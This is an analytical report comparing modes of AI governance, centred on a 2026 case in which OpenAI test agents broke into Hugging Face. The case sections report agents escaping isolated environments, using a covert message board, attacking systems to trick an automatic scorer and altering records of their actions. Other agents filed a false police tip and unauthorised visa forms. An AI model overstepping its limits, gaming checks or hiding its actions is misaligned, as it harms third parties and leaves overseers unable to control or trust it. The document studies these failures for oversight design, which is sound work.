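Governments formed a network of their AI institutes in 2024. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network's ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside companies and civil society groups, and completed their first joint guidance on evaluating AI.

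This network is closest to the shared form, since no member can order another to test a model. But it doesn't meet the conditions for that form well. It has ten members, more than Provan and Kenis recommend, and comparing tests of AI agents across countries and languages takes a lot of shared skill.

Agreement on goals may also have weakened. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the US government also removed "safety" from the name of its own institute in 2025 and from that of a consortium of about 280 organisations in May 2026. A name is weak evidence of what staff do, and the consortium still has a group working on chemical and biological security. But members could agree on how to run a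 test and still disagree about which score is alarming if one mainly wants to prevent catastrophes and another mainly wants wider use of AI.

On these conditions, a separate office would suit the network better. The United States could lead instead, because it is home to most of the leading developers and its institute, CAISI, already has testing agreements with them. A leader can also get things done when members disagree. But the network would then depend on one government's priorities, which changed sharply between 2024 and 2026. A separate office would avoid that dependence, but it would need money and staff whom ten governments trust with secrets. China isn't a member, so neither reform would bring Chinese developers under the network's tests.

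The six companies that signed the White House Accord have promised to meet regularly to set standards. Six is a good number for shared governance, but Provan and Kenis point out that organisations with similar purposes can find it harder to cooperate when they are rivals. The companies also probably agree more about preventing cyberattacks than about slowing down.

Elinor Ostrom's research gives some reason to think that meetings among developers could achieve more than game theory predicts. In laboratory experiments, people who shared a limited resource took less of it and earned more when they could talk to one another, even though nothing enforced their agreements. But developers have far more at stake than people in a laboratory, and antitrust law limits what they may agree to.

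A separate office could do jobs that rivals don't trust one another to do, but only if they give it the necessary powers. AI developers already have such an office, the Frontier Model Forum. Unlike the nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, it doesn't inspect its members.

### When overlapping checks help

Suppose three bodies each test a dangerous model, and each has a 40% chance of missing the danger. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all three miss it is

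0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%

Three mediocre checkers would therefore do better together than one good checker who misses 10% of dangers.

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that all three share a blind spot. For example, the developer may have chosen the data for all of them and left out the logs that show the problem. They then miss the danger together. In the other 80% of cases they make independent mistakes as before, so the total is

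0.2 + 0.8 × 0.064 ≈ 25%

Part of this increase occurs because the blind spot makes each checker less reliable on its own. If we adjust the numbers so that each checker still misses 40% overall, all three miss the danger about 21% of the time, still more than three times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

Adding more checkers barely helps, because even ten who might share a blind spot would all miss the danger 20% of the time. Halving the chance of a shared blind spot would cut the failure rate of three checkers from 25% to about 16%, lower than any number of extra checkers could bring it.

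Independence therefore requires more than separate employers, because evaluators may make the same mistakes if they test the same version of a model, interview the same staff or use the same AI system to read the logs. Joint guidance like that of the institutes' network makes results easier to compare, but if a recommended test misses a problem, everyone who relies on that test will miss it too. The institutes could agree on how to report results and still ask some members to use their own methods. A developer could help by letting each evaluator choose its own sample of logs.

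More checkers also raise more false alarms. Suppose each checker wrongly judges a safe model to be dangerous 5% of the time. If any of the three can veto a release, the chance that at least one blocks a safe model is

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%

The table shows what happens under other rules, assuming again that mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous model gets through | Safe model blocked |
|---|---|---|
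| One checker decides | 40% | 5% |
| Any one of three can block | 6.4% | 14% |
| Two of three must agree to block | 35% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree to block | 78% | 0.01% |

Requiring a majority to block a model almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets through nearly as many dangerous models as a single checker does. If one model in 100 is dangerous, replacing a single checker with three who each have a veto would stop about 34 more dangerous releases per 10,000 models and block about 917 more safe ones. This is worthwhile if a dangerous release does more harm than about 27 wrongful blocks, which is clearly true of a model that could help someone start a pandemic but not of one that is sometimes rude to customers.

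A wrongful block also does less harm if it is short. An AI evaluator's veto could be temporary, like a hygiene officer's emergency closure of a kitchen, and delay a release for two weeks while a second team repeats the test. It would make sense to limit each veto to risks its holder is competent to judge, so that a biosecurity group could delay a model over biological weapons but not over political bias.

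Most outside evaluators cannot block a release, so their warnings reduce danger only if someone acts on them. If the developer in the example ignored half of all warnings, a dangerous model would get past the three independent checkers about 53% of the time instead of 6.4%. Giving one competent body the power to delay a release could therefore do more good than adding several new evaluators.

### The Delegation Dilemma

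Having several centres of authority doesn't guarantee that any of them treats people well. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) uses a mathematical model to examine when people who hand decisions to a leader can stop that leader from exploiting them.

In the model, people can act alone or join a group with a leader. A group's members split a fixed cost, so each pays less in a bigger group. But followers lose something by giving up control, and the leader can take extra from any of them. A follower who notices can leave at the next opportunity, which leaves the leader with fewer people to split the cost.

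The threat of leaving weakens as the group grows. If the cost is 1, losing one member raises the leader's share from 1/3 to 1/2 in a group of three, but only from 1/15 to 1/14 in a group of fifteen. In a group of *m* people, including the leader, the leader does best by behaving well if

*a* × *s* × [1/(*m* − 1) − 1/*m*] ≥ *d* × (1 − *s*)

where *a* is the chance that an exploited follower notices and leaves, *s* is the chance that the game lasts until followers can next leave, and *d* is what the leader takes from that follower in each round.

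In the simulations, *a* was 1, *s* was about 0.95 and *d* was 0.4, which makes the right side of the inequality about 0.020. The left side is 0.023 for a group of seven and 0.017 for a group of eight, so seven is the largest group whose leader has reason not to exploit followers. Followers also lost 0.6 a round by giving up control, so groups of fewer than three were not worth joining. Thirty people would therefore need between five and ten groups. If exploited followers noticed and left only half the time, the largest safe group would shrink to five.

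The researchers ran ten simulations, each with 30 AI agents controlled by GPT-6 Luna, a small OpenAI model. Five began with one leader in charge of everyone and five with no groups. Each simulation had 20 periods of five rounds. Exploited followers had to leave at the end of a period, but many could later rejoin.

At least two groups of three to seven agents coexisted in 117 of the 200 periods, but these arrangements didn't last. Agents joined larger groups to save money, leaders exploited them, and the groups broke up and formed again. After the first period, followers were exploited in about 53% of the rounds they spent in groups in simulations that began with one leader, and 42% in those that began with none. Leaders kept most of the gains from cooperation. In the simulations that began with one leader, followers as a whole ended up slightly worse off than if they had all acted alone.

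Leaders often exploited followers, even though doing so always lost them a follower, at least for a time. They could attract replacements, and some of their explanations show that they expected to. The researchers also presented 1,988 of Luna's decisions to a larger model, GPT-6 Sol. Sol chose to exploit additional followers in about 42% of cases and Luna in 32%. Where only Sol did so, its explanations emphasised that new or returning members would fill the gap. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reveal the real cause of its choice.

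These results are weak evidence about real institutions. The agents had no courts, journalists or reputations, and the researchers chose what the agents stood to gain or lose. All 30 agents in each simulation ran on the same model, so they may have shared habits that 30 ministries or companies wouldn't. The simulations are better evidence that agents can fail to find or keep to an arrangement that is stable in theory.

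In the model, followers leave a leader who exploits them, but in AI oversight the party that can leave is often the developer, which may drop an evaluator for being too strict. That threat encourages evaluators to be lenient. The public, which bears much of the risk, usually can't leave at all.

### The case for and against a central body

International oversight is more scattered than national oversight. The OECD and UNESCO have published principles, the Council of Europe has written a binding convention, the G7 has a voluntary code, and the UN has a scientific panel that can't make rules. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), Cihon, Maas and Kemp considered whether to bring such efforts together. Drawing on the history of other international regimes, they judged that a central body would have more political power and be more efficient. But it could also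 be slow and hard to reform, and would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that a bad one might be worse than fragmentation.

*Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025), written for the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, calls efforts to consolidate AI governance premature. It prefers a "network of networks" modelled on the internet, which keeps working when one route fails. It also treats duplication as a natural experiment in which some bodies succeed and others fail.

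The internet is an imperfect model for distributed governance. Data can reach its destination by any of several routes, but overseers can't replace one another so easily. If the EU's AI Office failed, the UN panel couldn't order a model off the market. Natural experiments also need someone to compare the results, and they are a dangerous way to learn about risks that could cause a catastrophe the first time. Kerry and colleagues themselves caution that the internet helped to spread harmful information and that engineers had to add security later.

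The most obvious danger of having many overseers is that some models or risks go unchecked. The institutes' network leaves out China, the White House Accord covers six companies, and the EU's strongest powers apply to models on its market. Defenders of distributed governance say that any body can fill a gap without a central authority's permission. But it has to notice the gap first, so a public list of who checks which models for which risks would help.

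Some of the duplication among overseers is paperwork. If ten institutes each tested the main model of five developers, they would run 50 evaluations and ask many of the same questions. But repeating a test independently can expose a mistake, as the back-checks in Gujarat did. A sensible compromise is for overseers to share forms and incident reports but judge the most serious risks separately.

Forum-shopping, in which a party takes its case to whichever body is most likely to agree, can turn overlap into a weakness. In the earlier example, three checkers let a dangerous model through only 6.4% of the time when each could block it. If approval from any one of them were enough, the model would get through 78% of the time, much more often than with a single checker.

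Governments also choose the forums that suit them. In the 1980s, rich countries moved negotiations over intellectual property into trade talks, where they had more bargaining power, and obtained a stricter agreement in 1994. But changing forums can also get around obstruction. When UN arms talks failed to ban landmines in 1996, a group of countries negotiated a ban separately and signed it the next year. The ban was quick and strict, but major military powers such as the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

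Having many overseers can also diffuse blame, because each can say that another should have acted, and this may make them less careful. If three checkers relax because they rely on one another, and each misses 74% of dangers instead of 40%, together they do no better than one careful checker. Supporters of a central body argue that it would at least be clear whom to blame. But clear blame doesn't repair the damage, and a central body's mistake might go unnoticed if nobody else was checking. Distributed overseers can get some of the same clarity by naming in advance the body responsible for each decision, such as the one that must respond to an incident report within a day.

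### An agency for AI and the Manchester Compact

The best-known proposals for a central body copy the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Kerry and colleagues note that UN Secretary-General António Guterres and OpenAI's Sam Altman have both called for a similar agency for the most advanced AI.

Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* how governments could build such an agency gradually. It would grow out of the institutes' network, which would start with joint evaluations. Governments would then agree on safeguards at AI summits and let the agency monitor whether countries followed them. The agency could later try out data centre inspections. A separate agreement would bar exports of advanced AI chips to any country without a regulatory system that the agency had certified.

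The plan is more practical than it may sound because many steps in chipmaking have only one to three suppliers. Belfield contrasts this with nuclear technology, where each controlled item has between six and 59 manufacturers. But the plan assumes that frontier AI will continue to need enormous concentrations of advanced chips, and he accepts that more efficient algorithms or training spread over many sites would weaken the plan. It would also have less influence over a country that could make its own chips. He expects building such institutions to take years or decades.

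Even the IAEA doesn't have final authority. It can inspect sites and report violations, but the UN Security Council decides whether to impose sanctions, and any of the council's five permanent members can veto them. An AI agency with similar powers would gather and assess information centrally, but governments would decide how to respond to violations.

A strong agency would need both the United States and China. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. Britain is nevertheless trying to get both to support common principles. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies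 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

Unlike the institutes' network, the G20 includes China, but it has no inspectors and can't fine a developer. It also works by consensus. If each of its 21 members had a 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, at least one would object about 66% of the time. Real objections aren't independent, but the calculation suggests why the compact is likely to contain broader principles than a smaller group could agree on.

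Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. Waiting could help Britain avoid rules that conflict with other countries' rules, but slow negotiations abroad could delay binding rules at home. Incident disclosure may be the easiest part of the compact to agree on, since a government could share reports without letting anyone else decide which models its companies may release.

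## How the modes depend on one another: the 2026 OpenAI agent incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Within five months, nearly every kind of overseer had responded. The case is a rough test of three older theories about how far voluntary oversight depends on the state.

### Why voluntary oversight might need the state

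The shadow of hierarchy is an idea associated with the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who used the phrase for negotiations in which the parties know that a higher authority can impose a decision if they fail to agree. It helped the nuclear industry's institute to discipline its members. *The Shadow of Hierarchy and New Modes of Governance* (2008), by Adrienne Héritier and Dirk Lehmkuhl, examined how it affects industries that regulate themselves. Legislators threaten to pass a law that companies would dislike, and the companies change their behaviour to avoid it.

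A company that cares only about money will adopt a voluntary measure for this reason if

(*q* − *r*) × *L* > *c*

where *q* is the chance of a law if the company does nothing, *r* is the chance if it acts, *L* is what the law would cost it and *c* is the cost of the measure. Suppose a law would cost a developer $500 million and better monitoring costs $50 million. If the monitoring cuts the chance of a law from 30% to 10%, it saves $100 million on average, so it pays. If the chance was only 4% to begin with, the monitoring can save at most $20 million. A company that averts a law also averts it for its rivals, which gives each of them some reason to let the others pay.

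If this account is right, companies facing a weak threat will keep the promises that are easy or good for their business and neglect the harder ones.

The British sociologist Bob Jessop, in *The Rise of Governance and the Risks of Failure*, compares markets and states with "heterarchy", his word for partnerships whose members depend on one another but don't take orders from one another. Markets fail by allocating resources inefficiently, states by missing the goals they set, and partnerships when their members keep disagreeing about objectives and can't agree on new ones. He expects partnerships to work best in fairly stable conditions, and warns that trust becomes harder to maintain as the stakes rise. Both points bear on frontier AI, which changes every few months and has high stakes.

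Since every mode can fail, Jessop argues that success over time depends on the ability to switch between them. He uses "meta-governance" to mean managing the mix of modes, which is more hands-on than Kooiman's idea of setting principles. The state does much of the managing, partly for political advantage. On this view, a partnership can survive a weak threat if its members need one another enough. If the partnership fails, the government is likely to try a different mix.

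In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite picture enforcement as a pyramid. A regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If a company doesn't respond, the regulator moves up to warnings, fines and criminal charges, and at the top it can take away the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end near the base because companies know that harsher penalties can follow. A regulator with only one drastic penalty is in a weak position because companies know it will hardly ever dare to use it.

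Ayres and Braithwaite also worried that regulators might grow too close to the companies they persuade. They proposed giving a public-interest group access to everything the regulator sees, a seat in the negotiations and the same right to take a company to court. They would expect persuasion without the upper levels of the pyramid to work only on companies that already want to behave well.

### Six weeks of warnings

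OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in environments it meant to keep isolated. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how agents found unapproved ways to communicate and to get online, then attacked Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research network. Nobody at the company had told them to. An internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release drove most of the activity.

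OpenAI set the standards for these tests itself. It already used software to check models' written reasoning for misbehaviour during many training runs, but it did not run that software on these evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

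Staff had several earlier chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. According to OpenAI's technical report, responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and fixed some weaknesses, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders in charge of the response still did not know how much the agents' communication mattered.

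The attack on Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover that the intruders were its own agents until after another internal alert on 19 July.

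### Who disclosed and who judged

OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, and told the public on 21 July. California's frontier AI law did not clearly require even a confidential report, so these disclosures were a good example of self-governance. But Hugging Face had already gone public, which made silence risky for OpenAI. OpenAI did not publish its account of the June decision to let the tests continue until 26 August, more than a month after its first disclosures.

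Other developers then disclosed incidents of their own. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that Anthropic traced the first three cases it found to a testing partner's faulty setup, which had given Anthropic's model real internet access. The model used fairly simple methods, such as exploiting weak passwords. Meta also said its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

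Lianhe Zaobao's *白宫指Anthropic模型到政府网站耍诈 强制AI业者通报补救安全事故* reports that Anthropic disclosed new incidents in October. One of its agents had sent Philadelphia police a false tip in July about an unsolved murder, and a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. Anthropic had told the agent not to open accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not explicitly forbidden it to fill in forms. The company said the incidents had very little real-world effect. The police criticised it for taking more than two months to tell them.

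OpenAI investigated its own incident with help from CrowdStrike, a security company. It also invited METR and Redwood Research to examine the agents' behaviour, but only for the period from 7 to 13 July. The warnings in May, June and early July came before that period, so METR and Redwood could judge what the agents did during the attack, but not the staff decisions that had allowed the tests to continue. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* notes that METR said explicitly that its work was not a comprehensive investigation of the causes.

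METR and Redwood nevertheless clarified the agents' motives. OpenAI says a main reason for the attack was that the agents were searching for solutions online, although it also describes their efforts to satisfy the automatic scorer. The outside investigators told Fortune that the agents already knew how to produce the answers, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. About 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack. Some worked on altering records of their actions, which is more worrying for overseers than ordinary cheating because investigators need reliable records.

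The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assessed the incident in September. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel said the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. It was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that several layers of protection, including monitoring and response, failed at once. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control.

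On the day the panel published its brief, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must remain under human direction and control. dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports that the declaration pointed to the need for an independent supervisory body.

### Who could have stopped the tests

Before Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, only OpenAI knew enough to stop the tests. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack peaked, on-call staff advised against stopping them. Outside evaluators usually can't order a stop, and in this case they did not know there was a problem to ask about.

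The state's existing powers were poorly suited to the incident. OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California preserved the company's safety committee, which can halt a release, but OpenAI never planned to release the model that drove the attack. The European Commission could not enforce its rules until 2 August, about three weeks after the attack.

OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July. It later quarantined the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to deploy. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and the company said the work had come at significant cost. These were substantial sacrifices for a developer competing with others, but OpenAI chose them and could end them whenever it liked.

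OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity after one of the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. In June, the responders had needed a reason to stop. Making a pause the default is an improvement, but OpenAI still decides which alerts are severe, and its published rules give no outsider the power to order a pause.

### From questions to a lawsuit

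The table lists the main responses. By early December, none had led to a penalty against OpenAI over the incident.

| When, in 2026 | Response | Mode | What gave it force |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclose incidents | Self-governance | Reputation, and the risk that victims would speak first |
| August | 15 state attorneys general question OpenAI | Hierarchical | Power to investigate and sue |
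| August | METR and Redwood publish their review | Non-hierarchical, by invitation | OpenAI's consent and the right to publish |
| September | UN panel publishes its brief | Non-hierarchical advice | Expertise |
| September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Self-governance, brokered by the president | Public promises |
| September and October | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigates | Hierarchical | Subpoenas and consumer protection law |
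| October | Super Intelligence Force demands incident reports | Hierarchical in form | No stated penalty |
| October and November | Anthropic and OpenAI admit embedded evaluators | Non-hierarchical, by agreement | The developers' consent |
| October to December | European Commission questions OpenAI and Anthropic | Hierarchical | Possible fines under the AI Act |
| November | California sues OpenAI | Hierarchical | Court orders and penalties |

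The attorneys general, all Republicans, had begun their inquiry by 4 August, according to *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack* (Whitford, 2026). In *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI "released" an experimental model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's account contradicts the claim that it released the model.

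President Trump rejected new regulation but threatened to use existing law. MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force* quotes him promising to look for "BAD" through the criminal and civil justice system. The day after the companies signed the accord, news emerged that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and others for possible harm to consumers. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a source who said the agency took early steps before OpenAI's July disclosure, so the incident can't have started the investigation, though it may have made it more urgent. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in mid-October. The investigation does not establish that either company broke the law.

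The federal Super Intelligence Force took a harder line than the accord. On 9 October, its leaders responded to Anthropic's new disclosures by saying that reporting incidents and repairing the damage was "not optional". TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes that they named no penalty for failing to do so. The Force held its first meeting at the end of October. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that it agreed to develop procedures for companies to warn the government about breaches, and to set up a committee to coordinate law enforcement. It did not discuss new laws. The FTC's chairman helps lead the Force, so an official who asks companies to report incidents can also investigate them over what they report.

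California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair competition and public nuisance, alleging that it misled the public about safety and ran dangerous tests without adequate safeguards. He called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* explains that OpenAI had told his office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, which is not the same as 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

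California wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 violations against both named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The court might count violations differently, but an order to change OpenAI's practices is likely to matter more than the penalties. *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support that reply, but the reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public.

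The European Commission sent two rounds of questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic and received their answers on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they affected European companies and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who said the AI Act would not apply during testing but would once a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Commission could punish a failure of containment without being able to require better containment beforehand. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg of a broader reading, under which the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research.

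### How the predictions fared

The shadow of hierarchy explains the promises that followed the incident better than the failures that led to it. In May and June, OpenAI faced little threat of an American law on internal testing, and it did not use its reasoning monitors on some particularly risky tests. This fits the prediction that companies regulate themselves less when the state is unlikely to step in. But the agents also broke into OpenAI's own network, so even a purely selfish company should have wanted the monitoring without the threat of a law. Staff may have misjudged the danger, and a stronger threat from the state would not necessarily have corrected that mistake.

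By late September calls for regulation had grown, and six companies signed the accord. Its promises were less burdensome than a licensing law would have been, and the administration continued to reject new rules. These events roughly fit the inequality, but customers and employees were also alarmed, and the companies may have been responding to them. A threat of legislation can't easily explain OpenAI's disclosure in July, since Hugging Face had already revealed the attack.

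Jessop's account fits the sequence most closely. Between June and October Washington moved from negotiated testing to self-policing, then added a demand for incident reports and subpoenas. He also expects political advantage to influence such changes, and control of Congress was at stake in November. But his claim that every mode fails and governments keep switching would fit almost any sequence, so the match is only weak evidence for his account. His idea of meta-governance is more useful for identifying what was missing. The Force can coordinate federal agencies, but it has no authority over California's attorney general or the European Commission. No authority was responsible for making sure that somebody could stop the next dangerous test, although several asked OpenAI what had gone wrong.

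The enforcement pyramid was largely absent. Officials could ask questions or go to court, but they had few options in between, such as suspending one kind of test until a developer had fixed its containment. California's lawsuit might produce such an order, but long after the event. METR and Redwood came closest to being a public-interest third party, but they saw the agents' transcripts because OpenAI agreed to share them. They had no right to the records from June and no part in any negotiation with a regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid is partly a recommendation, which American governments have not followed for frontier AI, so these gaps do not refute it.

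A proper test of the three theories would compare developers under strong threats with developers under weak ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all faced similarly weak threats and all had incidents, which makes it harder to blame OpenAI's culture alone, as Bonta does. The known incidents are also only those that a company or victim noticed and someone disclosed, so a developer with worse monitoring might appear to have a better record.

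The case shows more clearly how much states depend on companies. Bonta's figure of more than 80 incidents came from OpenAI, which his office had subpoenaed in October. A subpoena can force a company to hand over its records, but the company will have no records of incidents it never noticed. Heavy penalties based largely on OpenAI's own records may lead other developers to look less carefully for similar incidents, while a trivial penalty may lead them to conclude that losing control of agents has few consequences. By the logic of the pyramid, the court should treat a developer that finds and reports its failures more leniently than one that hides them or doesn't look for them.

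## Do existing typologies cover these arrangements, or are new modes needed?

METR and Redwood Research's review of the OpenAI attack is hard to classify. Nobody commanded the reviewers, so the review wasn't hierarchical governance. OpenAI invited them and limited the dates they could examine, which looks like self-governance with outside help. But the reviewers published their own conclusions about why the agents had attacked, which looks more like co-governance.

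Some scholars would call the review a mixture of existing modes. Others want new categories, or think the existing ones miss the real problem.

### Three ways to sort governance

Kooiman's modes describe how the parties deal with one another. Two other well-known typologies start from different questions.

In *Neither Market Nor Hierarchy* (1990), the sociologist Walter Powell distinguished three ways of organising economic exchange, with examples from craft and high-technology industries. In a market, independent parties trade under contracts and settle disputes by haggling or going to court. In a hierarchy, managers give orders to employees. In a network, the parties need one another's strengths, return favours over time and protect their reputations.

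In *The Governance Triangle*, the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal (2009) classified governance arrangements by who takes part. Their triangle has states, firms and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) at its corners and is divided into seven zones: one for each type of actor alone, one for each pair and one for all three together. They developed it for voluntary standards on labour, human rights and the environment in international business, and counted trade unions and socially responsible investors as NGOs.

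*Strengthening International Regulation Through Transnational New Governance* (2010) argues that private schemes need more help from the state. It proposes that governments and international organisations "orchestrate" these schemes, either by supporting the good ones or by using public authority to direct them. Illinois does some of this by requiring developers to hire private auditors.

| Typology | Question | Classes | What it tends to miss |
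|---|---|---|---|
| Kooiman | How do the parties deal with one another? | Self-governance, co-governance, hierarchical governance | Competition for customers |
| Powell | What holds the exchange together? | Market, hierarchy, network | Whether any party is a public authority |
| Abbott and Snidal | Who takes part? | Seven combinations of states, firms and NGOs | Who can command whom |

Powell's and Kooiman's typologies overlap most on hierarchy, and Powell's networks resemble Kooiman's co-governance. But Powell has no separate class for an industry that governs itself, and Kooiman doesn't treat the market as a mode.

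### A test for a new mode

Any category leaves out some details of the arrangements it covers, and one that captured every detail of METR's work at Anthropic would fit nothing else. It is therefore reasonable to count an arrangement as a new mode only if placing it in an existing category would leave out something needed to explain how it works or fails.

The test needs two refinements. First, what the label leaves out must concern the relationship between the parties, since that is what a mode describes. Having better scientists does not put one inspectorate in a different mode from another with the same powers. Second, if labelling each pair of parties separately would capture what a single label leaves out, the arrangement combines existing modes.

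English restaurant hygiene regulation rightly fails this test. Calling the system hierarchical leaves out the customers who avoid restaurants with bad ratings, but those customers have an ordinary market relationship with the restaurants, so adding "market" as a second label covers them.

### Four hard cases

| Case | Kooiman | Powell | Triangle | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
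| METR inside Anthropic | Co-governance or self-governance | Network | Firms and NGOs | Anthropic can end the arrangement |
| Licensed private regulator | Hierarchical between the state and the regulator | A market supervised by a hierarchy | States and firms | Officials may be afraid to revoke a licence |
| Rivals under the White House Accord | Self-governance | Network of competitors | Firms | What a company would lose by cheating |
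| AI that monitors other AI | A tool in any mode | Part of the developer's hierarchy | No clear place | Whether the monitor shares the faults of the model it watches |

The triangle puts METR's work at Anthropic in the same zone as the founding of the Marine Stewardship Council, which a charity and a company set up together. But the charity helped create an independent body, whereas METR works under terms that Anthropic agreed to and can refuse to renew. *Who Can Say No?* offers a useful comparison from spaceflight, where NASA requires its most critical software to be tested by a separate team with technical, managerial and financial independence from the developers. METR does well on financial and technical independence because it takes no fee and reaches its own conclusions. Its managers are also independent of Anthropic, but Anthropic decides whether METR gets any access.

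This dependence is part of the relationship, so it meets one condition for a new mode. But the theory of regulatory intermediaries already explains it, because a developer that chooses its own evaluator has taken over much of the regulator's role. A fourth mode is therefore unnecessary, though anyone who classifies an embedded evaluator should record who can end the arrangement and what the other party would lose.

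A licensed private regulator needs two labels, one for its relationship with the state and one for its relationship with developers. The state can command the regulator by threatening to revoke its licence, while developers buy the regulator's services and can go elsewhere. Kooiman's modes barely cover the second relationship, in which credit rating agencies failed as competition made their ratings more generous. Powell's market category covers it well. Neither typology shows whether officials would dare to revoke the licence of a regulator that certified the whole industry, but that depends on the state's resolve and the number of regulators.

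Self-governance is too broad a label for rivals who police one another. It covers both the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, which had no way to punish members, and the private New York bank clearing house, which *Who Can Say No?* uses as a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined its members when rumours spread, published what it found, and suspended or expelled those that failed. Expulsion could harm a bank because it depended on other people's confidence. A developer expelled from the White House Accord would lose some goodwill, but it could still train and sell its models. The clearing house and the accord are both self-governance, and the strength of their sanctions explains much of the difference between them.

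AI that does part of the overseeing is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI uses software to read its models' reasoning, and the investigators of the July attack used AI agents to read transcripts. In both cases people decided what to do with the results, so the AI was a tool. *Who Can Say No?* applies an old legal rule, that one witness is no witness, to warn against relying on one model to check another. A monitor trained like the model it checks may miss the same things.

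The relationship changes if the software's decisions take effect automatically. OpenAI's new rule that staff should pause by default after a severe alert gives the alert more weight than a recommendation. Even a fully automatic stop would not necessarily be a new mode. When stock exchanges halt trading because prices have fallen by a set amount, traders are obeying a rule that people wrote in advance. Oversight by an AI system would come closer to being a new mode if the system chose its own grounds for stopping a model and nobody could readily overrule it. None of the monitoring in the OpenAI case had that authority.

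### The case for mixtures

The hard cases mostly support scholars who think the existing typologies suffice. Kooiman and his colleagues expected real societies to combine the modes in their typology. Keeping the existing categories also makes earlier evidence easier to use. Putting rival AI developers in a category of their own makes lessons from nuclear plants and chemical factories seem less relevant, even though AI developers face some of the same temptations.

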